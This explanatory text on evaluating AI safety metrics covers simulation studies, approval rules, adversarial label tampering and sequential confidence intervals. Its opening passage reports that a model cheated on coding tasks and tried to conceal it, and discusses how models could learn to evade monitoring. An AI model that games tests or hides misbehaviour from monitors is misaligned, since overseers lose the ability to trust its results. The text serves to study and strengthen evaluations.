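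Tasks that people score are less open to this kind of exploitation because they have no hidden test program to attack. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes some of these tasks. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. But human scoring is slower, and a model could still produce work that looks better than it is.

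METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved. It argued that if OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and attempts to conceal it, the same monitoring would probably catch more dangerous tendencies. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model with a dangerous tendency might take more care to hide it than Sol took when it cheated on coding tasks. METR recognised part of this problem and said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. The number of detected incidents depends on how often a model misbehaves and how likely the monitoring is to catch it, so a fall doesn't show which has changed.

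METR says a conventional test before release can't settle this question, because answering it requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that outside evaluators examine a developer's internal incidents and check whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour. For example, if training had penalised the model whenever monitors caught it misbehaving, a later fall in detected incidents would be much weaker evidence that its behaviour had improved.

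## Testing the procedure by simulation

Most formulas for intervals and tests are proven to work only on data that meet certain assumptions. A simulation study can show what happens when the data don't meet them. The evaluator generates artificial data with a known true answer, applies the procedure, compares the result with that answer and repeats this thousands of times. Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to show that, in small samples, normal-approximation intervals contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level. Simulation can also test complete procedures that no single formula describes, such as those with rules for discarding records or stopping early.

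### Planning the study

Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, divide the plan into five parts, which form the acronym ADEMP:

1. Aims: what the study should find out, such as whether an interval stays reliable when prompts come in groups.
2. Data-generating mechanisms: the programs that produce the artificial records.
3. Estimands: the true quantities that the procedures try to estimate.
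4. Methods: the procedures under test.
5. Performance measures: the numbers that summarise how well each method did.

The most important performance measures for safety metrics are bias, coverage, the false positive rate and power. Bias is the average estimate minus the true value, and the other three are proportions of the simulation runs.

Each measure is itself an estimate, because the study has a limited number of repetitions. Its standard error is called the Monte Carlo error. For a share C from R repetitions, such as coverage, it is:

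Monte Carlo error = √(C(1 − C)/R)

If the true coverage is 95%, the Monte Carlo error is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 repetitions and 0.2 with 10,000. A simulated coverage of 94% from 1,000 repetitions is therefore consistent with a true coverage of 95%. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 medical statistics articles with simulation studies and found that 93 didn't mention Monte Carlo error and only four justified their number of repetitions.

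### A study of one approval rule

Suppose a developer will release a model only if it gives harmful outputs to fewer than 5% of a certain class of requests. The evaluator tests 400 prompts, has a judge label the outputs and calculates a 95% Wilson interval. The evaluator approves the model if the whole interval lies below 5%, which happens when the judge flags 11 outputs or fewer.

The simulation is meant to show which flaws in the data make this rule approve bad models or reject good ones. The main estimand is the harmful rate in actual use. We set it to 5% to measure coverage and false positives (approvals of a model whose true rate is 5%), and to 2% to measure power.

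In the clean baseline, the prompts are independent draws from actual use and the judge makes no errors. The study then changes one factor at a time, with a mild and a severe setting for each:

- Contamination: a faulty logger marks 1% or 3% of records as harmful, whatever the output.
- Clustering: the prompts come in groups of two or ten rewordings, and all outputs in a group have the same label.
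- Shift: the test prompts are easier than real ones, so the model fails on 4% or 3% of them instead of 5%.
- Judge error: the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% or 2% of harmless ones.
- Tail weight: one failure in five, or one in 20, does 100 times as much harm as the others.

Tail weight doesn't affect a failure rate, so it needs a second estimand, the average harm per output, with an ordinary normal-approximation interval.

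Three settings for each of five factors give 243 combinations. Morris and colleagues recommend running every combination where possible, because changing one factor at a time can't show how factors interact. *Tidy simulation* (2025) says that the factors are among the most important things to show readers, though the ADEMP list doesn't name them, and that researchers commonly report them in a table.

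The approval rule depends only on the number of flagged outputs, so binomial probabilities give the correct figure for each row below. A simulation should reproduce these figures to within its Monte Carlo error, and a larger gap would suggest a mistake in the code.

| Change from the baseline | Bias, points | Coverage | Interval too low | Interval too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95% | 2% | 3% |
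| Contamination, 1% | +0.95 | 84% | under 1% | 16% |
| Contamination, 3% | +2.85 | 30% | under 1% | 70% |
| Groups of two | 0 | 86% | 6% | 8% |
| Groups of ten | 0 | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Shift to 4% | −1.0 | 88% | 12% | under 1% |
| Shift to 3% | −2.0 | 54% | 46% | under 1% |
| Judge wrongly flags 1% | +0.45 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| Judge wrongly flags 2% | +1.4 | 73% | under 1% | 27% |
| Shift to 3%, judge wrongly flags 2% | −0.36 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
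| The same, with 1% contamination and groups of ten | +0.59 | 27% | 34% | 39% |

In the last row, the judge's verdict and the logging fault also apply to whole groups.

### Reading the results

The baseline row comes first because poor coverage there would mean the method or the code is wrong. In that row the rule works as intended, approving a model with a true rate of 5% about 2% of the time and a model with a true rate of 2% about 89% of the time.

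The bias column helps explain a loss of coverage. Groups of ten cause no bias, so the interval must be too narrow. With a shift to 3%, the interval has the right width but is in the wrong place. Morris and colleagues suggest checking this by counting how often the interval contains the average estimate instead of the true value, and for the shift to 3% it does so about 95% of the time.

Testing more separate requests would make the clustered estimate more precise, but if an estimate is biased, a larger test makes coverage worse, as in the earlier example of distribution shift. A study of a biased method should therefore include several sample sizes.

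The last two columns separate false approvals from failures to approve an acceptable model, which are less dangerous. An interval that is too low leads to a false approval. Contamination and judge errors rarely cause false approvals in this design because they make the model look worse, but they reduce power. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, the chance of approving a model with a true rate of 2% falls from 89% to 56%.

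Combining factors can hide a problem. Coverage is 54% with the shift to 3% alone and 73% with the weaker judge alone, but 95% with both, because one lowers the measured rate by about as much as the other raises it. An evaluator who ran only the combination would think the procedure handles both.

Other combinations reduce coverage much more than each part does alone. For average harm, coverage falls from a baseline of 93% to 91% when one failure in five is severe, and to 63% when one in 20 is, because 37% of the datasets then contain no severe failure. Groups of ten alone reduce it to 46%. With both groups of ten and one severe failure in 20, coverage is almost zero, because about 90% of datasets contain no severe failure and give far too low an estimate, while the rest contain at least ten and give far too high an estimate.

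### Setting the tolerance in advance

No procedure keeps exactly 95% coverage in every row, so the evaluator has to decide how much loss of coverage is acceptable. *An Inverse Normal Transformation Solution for the comparison of two samples* (2017) treats a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% as robust if its actual rate is between 2.5% and 7.5%, and reports power only where the test meets that condition. The restriction on reporting power is sensible because a test that rejects too easily will also appear to have high power.

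For the approval rule, the evaluator might require coverage of at least 92.5% and no more than 5% false approvals. They should set these limits before running the study, because it is easy to justify loosening a limit after a favoured method has narrowly missed it. Only the baseline and the row with cancelling errors meet both limits. To avoid accepting a procedure just because its errors cancel, the evaluator can also require it to pass under each factor separately.

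The number of repetitions should match the tolerance. When the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, the true coverage is 91.8%, just below the 92.5% limit. With 1,000 repetitions the Monte Carlo error is 0.9 points, too large to distinguish the two reliably. With 10,000 it is 0.3 points, which is usually enough. Chance also matters more with many combinations. If true coverage were 95% in all 243, about six would still have estimated coverage below 93.7% with 1,000 repetitions each.

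By these limits, the evaluator shouldn't use the approval rule unless they can rule out the flaws it fails on. They could try a replacement, such as a rule that counts groups instead of prompts or corrects for the judge's errors. Testing both rules on the same artificial datasets makes the comparison more precise, because the random variation is the same for both.

### Simulating an adversary

The logger in this study produces noise in the same way whatever the evaluator does, but an adversary reacts to the procedure. If the evaluator discards severity scores above 90, a faulty logger may still write 100, but an adversary will write 89.

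A simulated adversary therefore has to choose its data after the evaluator has fixed the procedure. If A is the set of things the adversary could do, the performance measure is the worst result over that set:

worst-case false approval rate = highest P(approve, given a true rate of 5% and attack a), for a in A

The table shows how much this changes the result when the true rate is 5% and something other than the test determines eight of the 400 labels (2%).

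| Source of the eight labels | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| No interference | 1.9% |
| A fault replaces them with coin flips | 0.2% |
| A contributor supplies eight harmless records without seeing the rest | 2.3% |
| An insider sees every label and changes up to eight | 47% |

The insider succeeds so often because they need to change only enough labels to bring the failure count down to 11, so any test with 19 or fewer failures passes. A simulation with random faults would have suggested that 2% contamination makes false approvals less likely.

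The adversary may also want the model to fail. If an insider working for a competitor changed eight labels from harmless to harmful, a model with a true rate of 2% would have a 4% chance of approval instead of 89%.

The evaluator could limit the insider's chance of obtaining a false approval to 1.9% by approving only models with three or fewer flagged outputs. But a model with a true rate of 2% would then pass only 4% of the time, even if nobody interfered. Preventing changes to the labels is a much better defence than adjusting the threshold.

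Before running such a study, the evaluator should write down what the adversary can see and change. Morris and colleagues warn against confusing the information available in the simulation with the information available to the estimator. For example, a procedure that uses the true contamination share would look better in a simulation than it could in practice. The adversary, however, may know things the evaluator doesn't, such as which records are false.

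When there are too many possible attacks to try them all, the evaluator needs a program that searches for the worst one, and should run it again after every change to the procedure. The evaluator should then rerun the worst attack found with new random numbers, so that chance doesn't exaggerate its effect. The result is still only a lower bound on what a cleverer adversary could do, as with adaptive attacks on real defences.

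### Artificial data and real records

All the datasets so far come from simple formulas, and real evaluation data may behave differently. An evaluator can instead resample real records. With 10,000 scored outputs, for example, the evaluator can treat the rate among all of them as the true rate, repeatedly draw samples of 400, and check how often the intervals computed from those samples contain it. Resampling keeps features that a formula might miss, such as unusual score distributions, but the evaluator must draw whole groups of related prompts to preserve clustering.

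Like the bootstrap, this method can't produce anything that isn't in the records, so it can't test how a procedure handles harm too rare to appear in them. The records also contain the judge's errors, so the "true" rate is the rate at which the judge flags outputs.

Another mistake is to use resampling to measure a false positive rate when the records already contain a difference. For example, resampling the results of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on harmless prompts produces data in which o1's four-point lead is real, so the simulation can estimate power but not the false positive rate. Randomly swapping the two models' results on each prompt would create data with no true difference.

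Sauer, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data*, describe a compromise called Plasmode simulation, which resamples part of each record and generates the rest from a known formula. A safety evaluator could keep the real prompts, with their topics and groups, and generate the harmful or harmless labels from chosen probabilities. The true rate would then be known, and the mix of prompts would be realistic.

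Fully artificial data still have advantages over resampling, which may carry accidental patterns from the original data into the simulation unnoticed. Other researchers also can't repeat a resampling study without the dataset, which is a serious obstacle when the records are private conversations or dangerous outputs. A developer could instead estimate a few parameters from the records, such as the correlation within groups, and publish only those.

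Sauer and colleagues also distinguish realistic data from practically relevant data. A simulation is realistic if its settings match some real case, but relevant only if they match the range of cases to which people will apply the result. They note that simulation studies based on real data almost always use only one or two datasets, usually without explaining why. They recommend choosing datasets by stated criteria from a stated collection. For the approval rule, this would mean estimating the correlation within groups from every suitable public dataset, because the most convenient one may have an unusually low correlation.

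### Classical tests on skewed data

*Nonrobustness in classical tests on means and variances* (Bradley, 1980), an early large study, shows how much the answer can depend on the conditions simulated. Bradley examined standard significance tests, such as the t-test for comparing averages, using samples of 8, 16 or 24 from bell-shaped or L-shaped populations. In an L-shaped population, most values lie at one end and a few extend far towards the other, much as severity scores do when most outputs are harmless. He also varied the populations' relative variance, the significance level (5%, 1% or 0.1%) and whether the test was one-sided.

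Bradley usually computed 30,000 test results per condition. The 0.1% level requires this many repetitions because 1,000 would produce only one false positive on average. All the tests on averages had false positive rates too far from the nominal level under most conditions, and one failed under all of them. The tests on variances were extremely unreliable under almost all conditions.

Later work is more favourable to some of these tests. The review *Robust statistical methods and the credibility movement of psychological science* reports that, in simulations, skewness alone consistently leaves the false positive rate of the F-test, which compares the averages of several groups, close to 5%. Unequal variances inflate that rate, and skewness can reduce power. But *Robust distribution-free tests for the linear model* (2025) found that, with 100 cases and skewed or thick-tailed errors, the F-test's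 false positive rate was greatly inflated at strict significance levels.

These findings are compatible, because Bradley's overall conclusion also covers small samples, unequal variances, strict significance levels and one-sided tests. Skewness often makes errors more common in one direction and rarer in the other, so the two-sided error rate can look correct when a one-sided rate is badly wrong. Release decisions are usually one-sided, so a general claim that a test is robust to skewness is weak reassurance for safety work.

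One failed condition disproves the claim that a test always works. The number of failed conditions is much less informative because it depends on which conditions the researcher chose. We can't tell from Bradley's study how often the tests fail in practice without evidence about how often real data resemble his populations.

### A rule tested on data that fit its model

Zhou found no pair of real models whose tail indices differed by enough to pass all the rules. To test whether the rules could ever detect a difference, Zhou generated pairs of samples from generalized Pareto distributions with known tail indices, using 80 pairs for each combination of true difference and sample size. Zhou applied only the last two rules, which require non-overlapping intervals and a difference above the floor of 0.10.

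| True difference in tail index | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | At most 4% passed at any sample size |
| 0.05 | Under 10% passed at any sample size |
| 0.10 (the floor) | Levelled off at about 46% |
| 0.15 | 79% passed with 1,000 exceedances per sample, 90% with 1,500 |
| 0.20 | 61% passed with 500 exceedances per sample, 94% with 1,000 |

The 46% follows from the rule, because if the true difference is exactly 0.10, about half the estimates will fall below 0.10 however large the samples are. The rule reached 80% power only at 1.5 times the floor, with somewhere between 1,000 and 1,500 exceedances. The sample-size formula gives a minimum of 698.

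The check also confirms that Zhou's final comparison of real models had little statistical power, with about 300 exceedances per model. Even with 500 per model, the rule missed a difference of twice the floor 39% of the time.

With 80 pairs per cell, the Monte Carlo error is nearly six points at a pass rate of 46%. A pass rate of 4% is three pairs in 80, which is compatible with a true false positive rate from 0.8% to 10.6%. The rates were low at all six sample sizes, so the rule probably does control false positives in this setting, but more repetitions could have checked this with little extra computation.

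A more basic limit is that the artificial data came from the distribution the method assumes, so, as Zhou acknowledges, the simulation couldn't test the goodness-of-fit gate. It also left out the gates for similar means, similar TVaR and stability across thresholds. On the real toxicity scores, a bad fit and unstable estimates were two of the main sources of false results. The simulation confirms that the last step works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show how well the gates detect violations of those assumptions.

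### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

Evaluators can save money by scoring outputs a few at a time and stopping once the confidence interval is narrow enough, but ordinary intervals aren't designed for repeated checking. If an evaluator calculates a 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one excludes the true value is about 19%. An evaluator who uses the intervals to decide when to stop may stop at one that does.

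*CELEUS* (2026) proposes intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator checks the results. For each possible failure rate, the method runs a series of imaginary bets against that rate, starting with a capital of 1. If the rate is correct, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the interval contains every rate whose capital has never reached 20, so the chance that it ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%.

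To use fewer labels, the method also has a cheaper source predict each score, then focuses labeling on outputs where the prediction is likely to be wrong. It weights the results to correct for this selection.

The simulation compared CELEUS with an earlier method, Cer-Eval, which uses the same data to group prompts and to calculate its intervals. Each method stopped when its interval was five percentage points wide. Across 50,000 trials per method (50 runs of 1,000), the final interval missed the true rate 16.1% of the time for Cer-Eval and 2.1% for CELEUS, compared with an intended maximum of 5%. With that many trials, Monte Carlo error can't explain the gap. This is strong evidence that Cer-Eval can fall short of its claimed coverage, since one counterexample is enough to show that it can.

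The evidence for CELEUS is narrower because the simulation checked coverage only at the stopping point, and *CELEUS* states that this doesn't establish coverage at every round. The method defines each interval to lie inside the previous one, so once an interval excludes the true rate, all later ones do too, and the check at the stopping point would catch any earlier miss. The rounds after the stopping point are untested, and they matter to an evaluator who continues in order to get a narrower interval. Running every trial until the prompts run out, and recording whether any interval excludes the true rate, would test every round.

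The claim about every round depends on a mathematical proof that applies to any stopping rule. The proof assumes that the prompts are a random sample from the population of interest and that the software calculates the intervals exactly, but the experiments used an approximation that checks only a grid of possible rates. The simulation showed that this approximation did no visible harm in one artificial setting.

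Being able to stop at any time also requires more labels. On three real benchmarks, CELEUS needed a median of 3,156, 3,242 and 5,840 labels to produce an interval five percentage points wide. That was 54 to 62% fewer than a simpler method with the same kind of guarantee needed. But an ordinary 95% interval from a random sample of 1,537 outputs is at most about five points wide, whatever the failure rate. An evaluator who can choose the sample size in advance and keep to it would therefore need less than half as many labels.
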